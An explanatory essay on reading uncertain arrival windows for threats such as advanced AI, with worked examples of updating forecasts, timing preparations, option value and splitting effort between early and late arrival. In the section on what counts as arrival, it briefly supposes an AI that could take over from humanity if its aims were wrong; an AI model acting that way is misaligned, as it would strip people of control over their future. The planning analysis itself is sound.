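# Uncertain Arrival Dates: How Wide Forecast Windows Bear on When to Prepare for a Threat

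## What an arrival window is and how to read one

An arrival window is the range of dates within which a forecaster thinks a threat will probably begin. Astronomers can compute an asteroid's path years ahead and so predict the date it would arrive, but many threats cannot be dated this way. Seismologists cannot name the year of the next great earthquake on a fault, nor can cryptographers name the year a quantum computer will break today's encryption, and AI researchers disagree widely about when machines will transform the world. For threats like these, a planner gets a range, say 10 to 70 years, and has to decide when to start preparing. Some common mistakes about when to start come from misreading the range.

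### The message from the aliens

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the problem its best-known form in a talk at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London in November 2013. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he recalls asking the audience to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had told humanity it would reach Earth in thirty to fifty years. Russell writes that "pandemonium" would not begin to describe the reaction, yet the response to the expected arrival of superintelligent AI had been underwhelming. For a later talk, he turned the scenario into an exchange of emails. The aliens write, "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30-50 years," and receive an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns.

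A looser version appeared in print the following spring. In an article about the film *Transcendence*, which The Independent ran on 1 May, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) have the aliens announce "We'll arrive in a few decades" and humanity answer that it will leave the lights on. An earlier version of the article was already circulating by 22 April, when the blogger Eugene Wei quoted it in *We should take Skynet seriously*. In that version, the aliens send a text message. Retellings have since changed the details. The forum post *AI Risk timelines* (2026) describes the original as an email announcing arrival "in 50 years", which removes the uncertainty about the date that makes the case hard.

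People tend to react to such a message in one of three ways. Some think it is too soon to act. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, for example, compared worrying about superhuman AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a problem so remote that working on it now would be a waste of effort.

Others, such as Russell, want to start at once. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), he answers Ng by imagining an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work, because nobody can tell beforehand how long the work will take. This argument does not depend on an early arrival date, and Russell himself then estimated that superintelligent AI was about eighty years away. *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review on the blog Overcoming Bias, highlights the passage containing that estimate.

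The remaining reaction is to wait until the date is clearer, which makes some sense because early work may go into the wrong defence. But the philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that, for advanced AI, the uncertainty will probably not clear until the event is upon us, when only crude responses are still possible.

The message alone is not enough to determine who is right, because it omits how likely each year in the range is and how long the preparations take.

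### A worked window

Onset, or arrival, is the moment a threat becomes able to do its harm, and preparations must be ready by then. Lead time is the time from deciding to start those preparations until they work. It can be long even when the technical part is quick. In the slides for *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, Russell points out that a research community needs time to agree on standards and that a global regulatory framework would take longer still.

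An arrival distribution is a forecaster's full set of probabilities for when onset will occur, including the chance that it never does. Most forecasters state only a few points of it. For example, a forecaster might give a threat a 10% chance of onset within 10 years, 50% within 30 and 90% within 70. The remaining 10% covers both onset after 70 years and no onset at all.

Three points do not fix a whole distribution, so a reader has to fill in the gaps. The simplest way is to join the points with straight lines:

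- From now to year 10, the forecast has 10 percentage points to spread over 10 years, or 1% a year.
- From year 10 to year 30 it has 40 points to spread over 20 years, or 2% a year.
- From year 30 to year 70 it has another 40 points but twice as many years, so 1% a year again.

The median arrival date is the date by which onset is 50% likely, here year 30. The 80% interval runs from the date with a 10% chance of earlier onset to the date with a 90% chance, here year 10 to year 70. A newspaper would report this interval as "10 to 70 years", and there is a 20% chance that onset falls outside it. The mode is the single most likely date, but in this window onset is about equally likely at any date between years 10 and 30, where the probability is highest. The early tail is the part of the distribution in which onset comes much sooner than the median, here roughly the first ten years, which hold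 10% of the probability.

The distribution is skewed to the right, with the 90% date 40 years after the median and the 10% date only 20 years before it. Forecasts for new technologies usually have this shape because onset cannot come earlier than today but can be delayed almost indefinitely.

Planning also depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance of onset in the next year, given that it has not happened yet. The yearly figures in the list above are instead chances as seen from today. The hazard rate for a later year is that year's figure divided by the probability that the threat has not begun by the start of that year.

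### What a quiet decade means

If ten years pass without onset and the forecaster learns nothing else, the forecaster removes the 10% probability assigned to those years. The forecaster then divides every remaining probability by 0.9 so that they add up to 100% again.

The chance of onset in the next year is now 2% divided by 0.9, or about 2.2%, up from 1% at the outset. The chance of onset within the next decade has risen from 10% to 22%. The median date has also moved, from year 30 to year 35. Half of the remaining 90% is 45 points, and adding the 10 points already ruled out gives 55% on the original scale, which the forecast reaches in year 35. Because ten years have passed, the median is now 25 years away instead of 30.

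The same arithmetic works at any later date:

| Years passed without onset | Chance of onset in the next year | Chance in the next ten years | Median date | Years until the median | Chance of onset after year 70, or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% | year 30 | 30 | 10% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 22% | year 35 | 25 | 11% |
| 20 | 2.9% | 29% | year 45 | 25 | 14% |
| 30 | 2.0% | 20% | year 55 | 25 | 20% |

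From year 10 to year 30, the median in the fifth column stays exactly 25 years away. A forecaster who reported "25 years" in years 10, 20 and 30 would be holding to one forecast and updating it correctly, but would look like someone endlessly postponing a failed prediction. The joke about technologies that are always a few decades off is therefore weaker evidence against the forecasters than it sounds.

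This forecast gave a quiet decade a 90% chance, so a quiet decade is only slight evidence against it. Suppose a planner starts at even odds between the forecast and the view that the threat does not exist. Ten quiet years are 90% likely under the forecast and certain if there is no threat, so the planner's confidence in the forecast should fall from 50% to about 47%. Quiet years become strong evidence only after most of the window has passed, with confidence falling to 33% after thirty years and 9% after seventy.

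A median of "about 30 years" does not show how the hazard rate changes over time, which depends on the shape of the forecast. A threat with a constant hazard rate of about 2.3% a year has a median of 30 years, and after ten years without onset the median is still 30 years away. Some geologists' simplest earthquake models work like this. The window in the worked example has the same median but behaves differently, because its forecaster thinks onset is less likely in the first decade than in the two that follow, as they might for a technology that still has several obstacles to clear.

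### Why one number is not enough

Ord's essay gives a real example of how much information a single number leaves out. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and one of the best-known forecasters of early AI, published a probability distribution for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Split by US presidential terms, the forecast gave 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. "Four years" would fairly describe the median, but Ord says almost everyone would take it to mean between three and five.

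These figures are out of date. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a November forecast that Kokotajlo co-wrote, gives a 35–65% chance that such AI will arrive before 2028. It is still difficult to summarize a skewed distribution.

Newspapers had run into that difficulty a few months earlier. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research takes off in 2027. That year was roughly their mode; Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was already 2028. By January 2026 his median had moved to December 2030. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that he had "rolled back" the timeline. The forecasters did think progress had been slower than they expected. But according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines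 forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), four newspapers had compared the old mode with the date the group's new computer model gives when every input is set to its median, which can differ a good deal from the median arrival date. One of the four, the Washington Post, had also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median, which made a shift of about two and a half years look about a year longer.

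An earlier date might make a better headline than the median. *AI Risk timelines* argues that for a threat to everyone's life, the headline should be the date with a 10% chance of earlier onset, and that this date should also be the deadline for prevention. In the worked window, that would mean announcing year 10 instead of year 30. Year 10 is probably more useful for someone deciding when defences must be ready. But a headline year chosen this way will pass without incident nine times in ten, and Ord expects the public to dismiss forecasters when that happens.

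People who accept the same distribution can also sound as if they disagree. Using the worked window, one person can warn that the threat may arrive within ten years, and another can reply that it will very likely take longer. Both are right, and they differ, if at all, over which part of the distribution deserves attention.

### Whether the threat is real, and what counts as its arrival

In Russell's story the aliens are certain to come, but the date is unknown. *AI Risk timelines* contains a variant in which the date is known but the threat is uncertain. Astronomers spot an object heading for Earth, due this year, and estimate a 10% chance that it is a spacecraft. A planner might treat this like a 10% chance of onset in the first part of a window, and for the coming year that could be correct. But the danger ends if the object flies past, whereas in the worked window the yearly danger has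 doubled after ten quiet years. Forecasts of real threats often combine both kinds of uncertainty in the words "later or never", so it helps to ask a forecaster how much of that remaining probability is "never".

Unlike with aliens, people have some say over whether and when AI arrives, as Russell noted in the original talk. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues therefore assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. A window based on that assumption cannot show that preparing by delaying AI would be futile.

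What would count as arrival can also be unclear. Ord illustrates this with hikers looking up at a mountain whose peak rises through the clouds. They talk about what it will be like to stand inside a cloud, and then above it. Hours later they notice a faint haze, which gradually thickens until they can see only eight metres, then thins again. They can't say at any step that they have just entered the cloud, though at some point they are plainly in it, and later plainly above it. The idea of the cloud is still useful, because it leads them to rope themselves together for the poor visibility and pack cameras for the view. It is most useful while they are planning the route from the ground, and least useful in the haze.

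In this picture, human-level AI is the cloud and superintelligence is the clear air above it. Ord thinks the haze has already begun, and mentions a February 2026 *Nature* article arguing that existing systems qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

Forecasters who want a checkable answer replace the vague idea with a list of tests. One question on the forecasting site Metaculus counts "weak" AGI as arriving when a single system passes a form of Turing test, solves a set of pronoun puzzles, does well on a school mathematics exam and learns the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A commenter on *AI Risk timelines* objected that developers could train one system on just those tasks, and that it need not be dangerous. The post's author replied that the question demands a unified system, which would in practice be capable of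 much else. Even if that is right, a system could pass the tests years before or after the world is in danger, so a 10% chance of one event cannot be read as a 10% chance of the other.

Ord chooses the threshold according to what the planning is for. He uses the point at which AI changes civilisation, for example when it could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, has put half of all people permanently out of work, or has doubled the pace of technological progress. These would not all happen on the same day. But plans that produce results after such a point are likely to be badly disrupted, so lead time has to be measured to that point, whatever people call the AI involved.

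## When to start preparing: lead time, the cost of delay and the value of waiting

A planner who knows when a threat will arrive can start preparing when the time left equals the lead time. If the threat is due in 30 years and the defences take 20 years to build, the planner can wait ten years. Starting sooner ties up money for no gain, and starting later means the defences will not be ready in time. Cryptographers apply a rule of this form, called Mosca's inequality, to encryption that quantum computers may one day break.

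When a forecast gives a range of arrival dates instead of a single date, the planner can only work out the probability that the threat arrives before preparations are finished. If work begins today, this is the probability that the threat arrives within the lead time.

In the example window, the chance of onset is 1% a year for the first 10 years, 2% a year for the next 20 and 1% a year for the 40 after that. If preparations take 20 years and begin today, they will be ready in year 20, and the chance that onset comes first is 10% + 20% = 30%. Starting a year later raises that chance to 32%, and starting ten years later raises it to 50%.

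A planner who treats the median, year 30, as a known date will choose that ten-year delay, because 20 years of work started in year 10 would finish just in time. But the work has an even chance of finishing late.

These percentages are calculated from today. If ten years pass without onset, the chance of being late for work that starts then is 44%, because 40 of the remaining 90 percentage points fall before year 30. This is lower than 50% only because it excludes the cases in which the threat arrived during the wait.

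### What a year's delay costs

Suppose the preparations cost $10 billion, the planner pays all of it at the start, and money earns 3% a year. Putting off the start by a year saves $0.3 billion in interest and adds 2 percentage points to the chance of being late. The saving and the added risk balance when

break-even loss = (interest rate × cost of preparing) ÷ (chance that onset falls in the extra year) = (0.03 × $10 billion) ÷ 0.02 = $15 billion.

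If being late would cost more than $15 billion, starting now is better than starting next year. (This ignores the 1% chance that the threat arrives during the year of waiting, before the planner has spent anything. That chance matters for discounting, below.)

The "extra year" in the formula is year 21, when the delayed defences are missing, so this decision depends on the forecast for that year. For a five-year project with the same forecast, the relevant year is year 6, when the probability is only 1% and the break-even loss is $30 billion.

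The comparison with next year also rests on the assumption that the work is worth doing at all. Preparations that start today will be ready for an onset between years 20 and 70, which has a 60% chance. They will also be ready for a later onset, but the last 10% covers both that and no onset at all. Ignoring onsets after year 70, spending $10 billion is worthwhile only if the loss it averts is above about $17 billion. This threshold is close to the one for starting now rather than next year. The two are further apart if the planner also discounts future losses at 3%, because most of the losses that the work averts are decades away. Starting now then beats starting next year if the loss is above about $27 billion, but the project is worth doing only if it is above about $52 billion. A planner who counts a death in fifty years the same as a death today can use the thresholds without discounted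 losses, as the rest of this section does.

Assuming that preparation is all or nothing makes delay look more attractive than it often is. Suppose the first $1 billion of work buys half of the protection and the other $9 billion buys the rest. Delaying the cheap part for a year saves only $0.03 billion and leaves half of the loss exposed. The break-even loss is therefore $3 billion for the cheap part, compared with $27 billion for the expensive part. A planner who expects a loss of $20 billion should start the cheap part today and delay the expensive part.

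The other is that the planner pays the full cost at the start. If the planner instead pays $0.5 billion a year for twenty years, the plan costs about $7.5 billion in today's money, a year's delay saves only about $0.22 billion, and the break-even loss falls to $11 billion. Paying by instalments matters even more when the planner might learn something and stop (see the numbers below).

### Does a wider window mean starting earlier?

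It is tempting to conclude that the less anyone knows about the date, the sooner preparation should begin. Sometimes that is right. Compare the worked window with a narrow one that has the same median, in which every arrival falls between years 25 and 35 and each of those years is equally likely:

| Lead time | Chance of being late, narrow window | Chance of being late, worked window | Added by a year's delay, narrow window | Added by a year's delay, worked window |
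|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0% | 10% | 0 points | 2 points |
| 20 years | 0% | 30% | 0 points | 2 points |
| 30 years | 50% | 50% | 10 points | 1 point |
| 40 years | 100% | 60% | 0 points | 1 point |
| 50 years | 100% | 70% | 0 points | 1 point |

With a 20-year lead time, widening the window raises the chance of being late from 0% to 30% for a planner who starts now. If the window is narrow, the planner can safely wait five years but must then start promptly, because each further year of delay adds 10 percentage points to the chance of being late. The wide window creates no such deadline, since each year of delay over the next ten adds the same 2 points.

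With a 40-year lead time, widening the forecast instead lowers the chance of being late, from 100% to 60%. Under the narrow forecast, the planner should look for a quicker project, even if it is cruder. The 40-year project has a 40% chance of finishing in time under the wide forecast, so it becomes worth considering if the loss is large enough, and delaying it would reduce that chance.

The 30-year row is the clearest case in which being less sure of the date gives a planner less reason to hurry. Both forecasts give an even chance of being late, but a year's delay adds ten times as much to that chance under the narrow forecast. The break-even loss is therefore $3 billion under the narrow forecast and $30 billion under the wide one.

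A wider forecast window favours starting sooner only if it makes the threat more likely to arrive around one lead time from now, when preparations begun today would be finished. Knowing only that the arrival date is uncertain is therefore not enough to decide when to start.

Uncertainty about the lead time has much the same effect as uncertainty about the date, because both affect the gap between the end of the work and onset. Suppose the work is equally likely to take 10 years or 30, instead of exactly 20. The chance of being late then rises from 0% to 25% under the narrow forecast but stays at 30% under the wide one. Russell's point that nobody can know beforehand how long an asteroid defence will take is therefore strongest when the date is fairly certain, as it is for an asteroid.

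### The case for waiting

In these calculations, the planner gains only interest by waiting. Economists have a better argument for waiting, which they first used to argue for protecting wild land.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how to choose between preserving and developing land when development is irreversible and the value of preservation is uncertain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

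Suppose there are two periods, and in the second, development will turn out to be worth either $10 million more than preservation or $10 million less, with even odds. A planner who leaves the land alone until the answer is known can build in the good case and preserve in the bad one. That flexibility is worth $5 million on average, and building now gives it up. A planner who compares only averages would miss this loss, because development and preservation are worth the same on average.

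Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the general version as a difference between two quantities:

option value = average of the better choice in each case − the better of the two averages.

It can never be negative, because choosing after seeing the answer is never worse, on average, than choosing before.

In Arrow and Fisher's setting, postponing the commitment protects the forest. In *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to a firm deciding whether to build a factory. The price of its product may rise or fall next year, and the firm cannot get its money back once it builds. Even if the factory looks profitable today, the firm may do better to wait and build only if the price rises. A defence against an uncertain threat can resemble the factory, because the planner cannot recover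 the money spent on it.

In the worked example, suppose there is a 10% chance of learning during a year's wait that the preparations would be useless, perhaps because the threat turns out to need a different defence. Waiting then saves an average of $1 billion of the $10 billion cost, on top of the $0.3 billion in interest. The break-even loss rises from $15 billion to $1.3 billion ÷ 0.02 = $65 billion, or about $70 billion after allowing for the fact that delaying useless work does no harm. Each extra percentage point in the chance of learning that the preparations would be useless adds roughly $5 billion to the break-even loss.

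When the possible loss is very large, however, a modest chance of finding the work useless does not justify waiting. If being late would cost $1 trillion, waiting a year is worthwhile only if that chance is at least about two-thirds. The same reason cannot justify waiting a second year, because the planner will already have the answer. The break-even loss then returns to $15 billion unless there is something else to learn.

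Fisher argued that the environmental and investment versions of option value are formally the same. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* disputes Fisher's proof. It splits the investment version into the value of new information, which matches Arrow and Fisher's concept, and a value of postponement that exists even without uncertainty. In the worked example, new information is worth $1 billion and postponement $0.3 billion, so a planner who expects to learn nothing can count only the $0.3 billion.

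The larger sum also depends heavily on paying up front. If the planner spends $0.5 billion a year and can stop, a year's work on a useless defence wastes $0.5 billion instead of $10 billion. Waiting then saves only $0.05 billion on average through learning, plus the $0.22 billion in interest, and the break-even loss is about $14 billion instead of $65 billion. The strength of an argument for waiting therefore depends partly on whether the first year of work commits the planner to the rest.

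The mathematical result also covers fewer cases than is often assumed. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) explain in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the 1974 papers proved it only for all-or-nothing choices, or for benefits that rise in proportion to the amount invested. Later economists, beginning with Larry Epstein in 1980, found cases with gradual choices where the prospect of learning leads to a larger irreversible commitment. Narain and colleagues reply that some conditions economists had thought necessary for the result are only sufficient, so it holds more widely than the critics thought. They regard the two genuine exceptions as special cases that probably have little practical importance. The principle is probably a sound default for gradual preparations, but it has not been proved for them in general.

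### Sunk spending and lasting damage

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, considers two things that planners cannot undo, spending and environmental damage. A power station that buys filters for its chimneys cannot recover the cost, which favours waiting. But greenhouse gases stay in the air for many years and an extinct species does not come back, which favours acting now. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out both effects, so it can lead planners to act too early or too late.

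An example in Pindyck (2001), *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, shows how close the cost of delay and the value of waiting can be. A policy costing $2 billion would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and 2% of the accumulated pollution disappears naturally each year. At a discount rate of 4%, the policy's benefits are worth $2.5 billion, so by the ordinary calculation it should be adopted at once.

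Now suppose the government can wait ten years, after which the damage per ton will turn out to be either $10 or $30, with even odds. At $10, the policy would not be worth its cost. Waiting delays the $2 billion expense and leaves only an even chance of ever incurring it, a saving worth $1.330 billion today. The extra pollution costs $1.243 billion. Waiting is therefore better by $87 million, even though the policy passed the ordinary test by half a billion dollars.

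If the pollution disappears at 1% a year instead of 2%, the cost of waiting rises to $1.492 billion and the government should act now. On Pindyck's figures, it should also act now if it could reverse the policy after ten years and recover at least about three-quarters of the money.

Pindyck then makes the future damage more uncertain without changing its average, setting it at either $0 or $40 a ton. The advantage of waiting grows to $506 million, even though the bad case is now worse. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". If the news is bad, the government will adopt the policy in year 10 anyway, so the value of waiting depends only on how much it would regret the spending if the news is good.

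This result depends on a lead time of zero, an assumption that fails for most catastrophes. In Pindyck's example, emissions stop on the day the government adopts the policy, so a government that gets bad news in year 10 can stop further emissions that year. With a 20-year lead time, emissions would continue until year 30. The bad case would then matter a great deal, because acting on the news might be too late.

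Economists have studied the effect of lead times mainly for firms, under the name "time to build". Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, simplifies a 1996 model by Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange. When the lead time is short, uncertainty discourages investment, as in Dixit and Pindyck's factory. When it is long enough, some additional uncertainty encourages investment, but a great deal still discourages it. A firm that waits for prices to rise before building will miss years of high prices, and it misses more the longer construction takes. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* shows that, with no discounting and a lead time above a certain threshold, the best plan has the same timing and size under uncertainty as under certainty. These models concern profits, so their numbers do not carry over to disasters, but they show that the usual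 advice to wait when uncertain comes from models in which acting is quick.

*Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* presents a model in which sunk policy costs favour acting later and lasting damage favours acting sooner. Sims notes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that sunk costs often outweigh lasting damage in such models, and revisits the finding for a tipping point that policy could still avoid. Pindyck describes a model by Charles Kolstad in which people who expect to learn quickly should pollute less at first if the policy has no sunk cost. If part of the cost is sunk, faster learning can push early pollution either way.

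The damage from a threat that could end a civilisation would be permanent, and no plausible amount of unrecoverable spending is comparable. Some preparations, though, are harder to undo than a funding programme. A worldwide ban or a new security agency may last for decades after the reason for it has gone, and a planner should count that against it. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for such measures than for research that can stop next year.

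### When does waiting bring information?

Fisher writes that the option to postpone has value only because the planner is assumed to learn something by waiting. The OECD lists three conditions for this value, which are uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to gather new information. People who advise waiting usually show that the first two hold but assume the third.

A planner learns little about a threat with a wide window just by waiting, since even a decade without its arrival is only weak evidence against the forecast. Pindyck saw little evidence that time was resolving the uncertainty about global warming, acid rain or species extinction. Waiting still has value in his main model because the government can observe the current damage from pollution as it changes, even though the future stays uncertain. In one of his examples, the ordinary calculation puts the threshold for acting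 at $16 of damage a ton, and accounting for uncertainty doubles it to $32. A threat that does no harm before onset gives the planner no such information, because the damage stays at zero until the threat arrives.

Waiting can still reveal which defence to build, or make a defence cheaper. Learning which defence to build matters most when a threat is distant and people can barely tell which work will help against it, a problem Ord calls nearsightedness.

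Information is useful only if it arrives early enough to act on. If a reliable sign will appear five years before onset, a planner whose defences take five years to build can wait for it at no risk, but one whose defences take 20 years could only improvise once it appeared. The value of a warning therefore depends as much on the lead time as on the warning itself, and anything that shortens the work, such as drafting emergency laws in advance or stockpiling parts, makes waiting safer. None of these models contains evidence about whether advanced AI will give such a sign in time.

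Some information comes only from doing the work. For example, planners have to start drafting an international standard to find out how long it takes to agree one. In such cases, a planner who waits a year knows no more than before and has a year less to prepare, and would learn more from a small early project.

### How a hazard rate acts like a discount rate

The chance that a threat arrives next year also affects the value of everything a planner hopes to enjoy later. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, considered a person who does not know when they will die. Such a person should weight the enjoyment of each future year by the probability of being alive then.

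With a constant hazard rate *h*, the probability of surviving *t* more years is e^(−*ht*). Ordinary discounting at a rate *r* multiplies a benefit *t* years away by e^(−*rt*). Applying both factors multiplies the benefit by e^(−(*r*+*h*)*t*), which is the same as discounting at *r* + *h*. For example, a 2.3% hazard rate and a 3% discount rate are together equivalent to a 5.3% discount rate.

Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, in *The Optimal Depletion of Exhaustible Resources* (1974), found the same effect for a natural resource that an invention might replace. If the invention would make the remaining stock worthless, the stock's owners should add the invention's hazard rate to their discount rate and use the stock as though they were more impatient. The argument applies to any event that ends the benefit, whether or not the event is bad.

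The effect is much larger for slow projects. At 3% interest, a project that pays $1 billion a year from today until onset is worth about $33 billion if there is no threat and $19 billion under a constant 2.3% hazard. If the same project takes 20 years to build before it pays anything, the hazard cuts its value from about $18 billion to $6.5 billion, a loss of nearly two-thirds.

Defences, by contrast, are useful when the threat arrives, but they have to be ready before then. At that hazard rate, a defence with a 20-year lead time has a 63% chance of being ready before onset, and one with a 40-year lead time has a 40% chance. The slower defence therefore has to be almost 1.6 times as effective to be the better choice, even before counting interest.

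The starting rule needs the same correction. There is a 1% chance that onset comes in the next year, and a planner who has waited will then not spend the $10 billion on defences that cannot be ready in time. Waiting therefore saves another $0.1 billion on average, as if the interest rate were 4%, and the break-even loss rises from $15 billion to $20 billion. So a chance of onset in the coming year counts slightly against starting a 20-year project, which would be finished too late to help. It favours measures that work within the year.

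A constant, known hazard rate is a simplifying assumption, though. *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) shows that if the rate is unknown, the discount rate should fall for more distant benefits. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 1% or 5% a year, so that it averages 3% today. If 30 years pass without the event, the rate is probably 1%, and the average falls to about 1.9%. A planner who applies 3% throughout will undervalue projects whose benefits arrive late. In the worked example, the hazard rate rises and then drops across the window, so no single discount rate can represent it.

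Pindyck remarks that a catastrophe that arrives at random has a "very limited effect" in models, because it simply raises the effective discount rate. In the model he has in mind, by Urvashi Narain and Anthony Fisher, people can also lower the chance of catastrophe by polluting less. If a policy cut the hazard from 2.3% to 1.3%, the project that pays $1 billion a year would gain more than $4 billion in value, and anything else the catastrophe would end would gain value too. A planner who treats the hazard as a fixed addition to the discount rate will see a reason to enjoy things sooner, but may overlook the benefit of reducing the hazard.

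### What the models take for granted

All of these models require the planner to estimate how likely onset is and how much harm being late would do. They then work out what follows from those estimates, which makes them useful for showing which disagreements matter. In Pindyck's main example, raising the discount rate by one percentage point moves the trigger for action about as much as raising the yearly uncertainty about damage from 20% to 30%. Climate economists argue mostly about the discount rate, but the uncertainty may matter more, because its plausible range is far wider than the roughly 2% to 5% they consider plausible for the discount rate.

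The worked example can sort disagreements in the same way. If one person thinks being late would cost $12 billion and another thinks it would cost $30 billion, they disagree about whether to start, and better forecasts of the date might not reconcile them. If their estimates are $500 billion and $5 trillion, both should start now unless they expect to learn a great deal next year, and they can argue about the size of the loss later.

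The calculations also assume a single planner with a fixed forecast, whose work does not change the date of onset. That last assumption suits earthquakes better than AI, where some preparations would delay the technology and others might speed it up. The calculations also use average losses, so a planner who would accept a higher average loss to avoid the worst outcomes should start preparing at lower break-even figures than those given here.

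Perhaps the most optimistic assumption is that a planner who delays for a year will reconsider when the year is over. In the worked example, each of the next ten years of delay adds the same 2 percentage points to the chance of the loss, so no year gives a stronger reason to stop waiting than the year before. For a threat that would cost $100 billion, delaying all ten years saves about $2.6 billion in interest but adds $20 billion to the expected loss.

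## How to divide effort between early and late arrival

The starting rule treats preparation as a single project, but a planner usually has several to choose from. Some help only if the threat comes soon, and others only if it comes late. Toby Ord gives the example of a town below a volcano, where some experts think an eruption could come within a year and others expect ten years or more. If it came within a year, only an evacuation plan could help. With ten years, the town could also build earthworks to divert the lava, but it would have to start before it knew whether it had the time.

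Most of the work on how to split a budget in this way concerns advanced AI.

### When arrival looks decades away

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked which kinds of work should come first in reducing existential risks, which are those that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

Ord's reason for waiting is that researchers are nearsighted about which work will prove useful. A researcher might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer and then find that another danger was more serious, that regulation would have done more good, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done so far ahead was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

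Other kinds of work are worth more when done early. Course setting, or choosing a direction and turning towards it, saves more wasted effort the sooner it happens. Self-improvement brings lasting gains in ability from, say, a degree or a better-run organisation, and early gains can be used for longer. Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Ord estimated that money invested in the stock market would buy about twice as much labour in two or three decades, while an hour spent recruiting supporters could produce a hundred hours of their work.

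He was less sure about serial depth, the number of steps that must be done in order, like building the storeys of a skyscraper. If research has many such steps, hiring more people at the end cannot make up for a late start. But the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

The gain from recruiting depends on how much time is left. To turn one hour into a hundred over thirty years, a movement has to grow by about 17% a year. At that rate, one hour becomes fewer than five hours after ten years and about 1.6 hours after three years. Ord also expected growth to level off once a movement had recruited the people easiest to reach.

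A survey of 174 experts, recent in 2014, gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, and the median among a group of leading researchers was 2050. That seemed to leave plenty of time, so Ord advised spending the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth. Money, skills, supporters and political influence stay useful whichever defence turns out to be right, so the difficulty of seeing far ahead matters less for them. Most specific research could wait until later decades. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was credible, win the respect of academics or keep a young movement going, because its main value lay in course setting and growth.

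This advice depends heavily on the median date. A movement that spent 2014 to 2024 recruiting and saving would have had few finished defences if AI had arrived in 2022, and the essay says little about how much weight to give that possibility.

### Why an unlikely early arrival can deserve more effort

Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that only people working today can prepare for a threat that arrives in five years, while others will have decades to prepare for one that arrives in fifty. If extra work on a problem becomes less useful as the total grows, today's work may do more good when it targets early arrival, even if early arrival is unlikely.

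To estimate how much more, he compares the problem of making AI safe if it reaches roughly human level within 20 years with the same problem if it takes 20 to 70 years. He leaves out the possibilities that it takes longer or never happens, because today's work is less likely to matter in those cases.

The value of a little extra work on either problem is the probability of facing that problem times the chance that the extra work solves it. That chance is hard to estimate because nobody knows how difficult either problem is, even to within a factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt argues that, given this uncertainty, each doubling of effort should add roughly the same amount to the chance of success. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, so one extra researcher-year adds ten times as much in the smaller field. If *x* is total effort, the chance of success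 rises with log *x*, and one more unit of effort adds an amount proportional to 1/*x*.

This gives his first model:

value of early work ÷ value of late work = (*p*ₛ ÷ *p*ₗ) × (*n*ₛ ÷ *n*ₗ) × (*r*ₗ ÷ *r*ₛ)

The subscripts stand for "soon" and "later". *p* is the probability of facing the problem. *n*, which accounts for nearsightedness, is how relevant today's work will prove to be when AI arrives. *r* is the total effort the problem will have received by then, and it enters inversely because a larger total makes each extra unit less valuable.

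In the median estimates from researchers at the institute, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, and the late problem would receive 10 times as much effort. By these estimates, extra work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as extra work on late arrival (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3), even though early arrival was much less likely.

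That model assumes that work today does not attract more work later, the growth effect that Ord thought so important. Cotton-Barratt's second model takes the opposite extreme. Total effort on each problem grows exponentially, so a contribution that raises today's total by 1% also raises the total in every later year by 1%. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whenever AI arrives. The value of a contribution then depends only on the probabilities and on its size relative to past work. The median estimate was that the late problem had received 3 times as much past work, so work on early arrival is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as valuable as work on late arrival. Under this model, late work is therefore worth about 1.5 times as much as early work.

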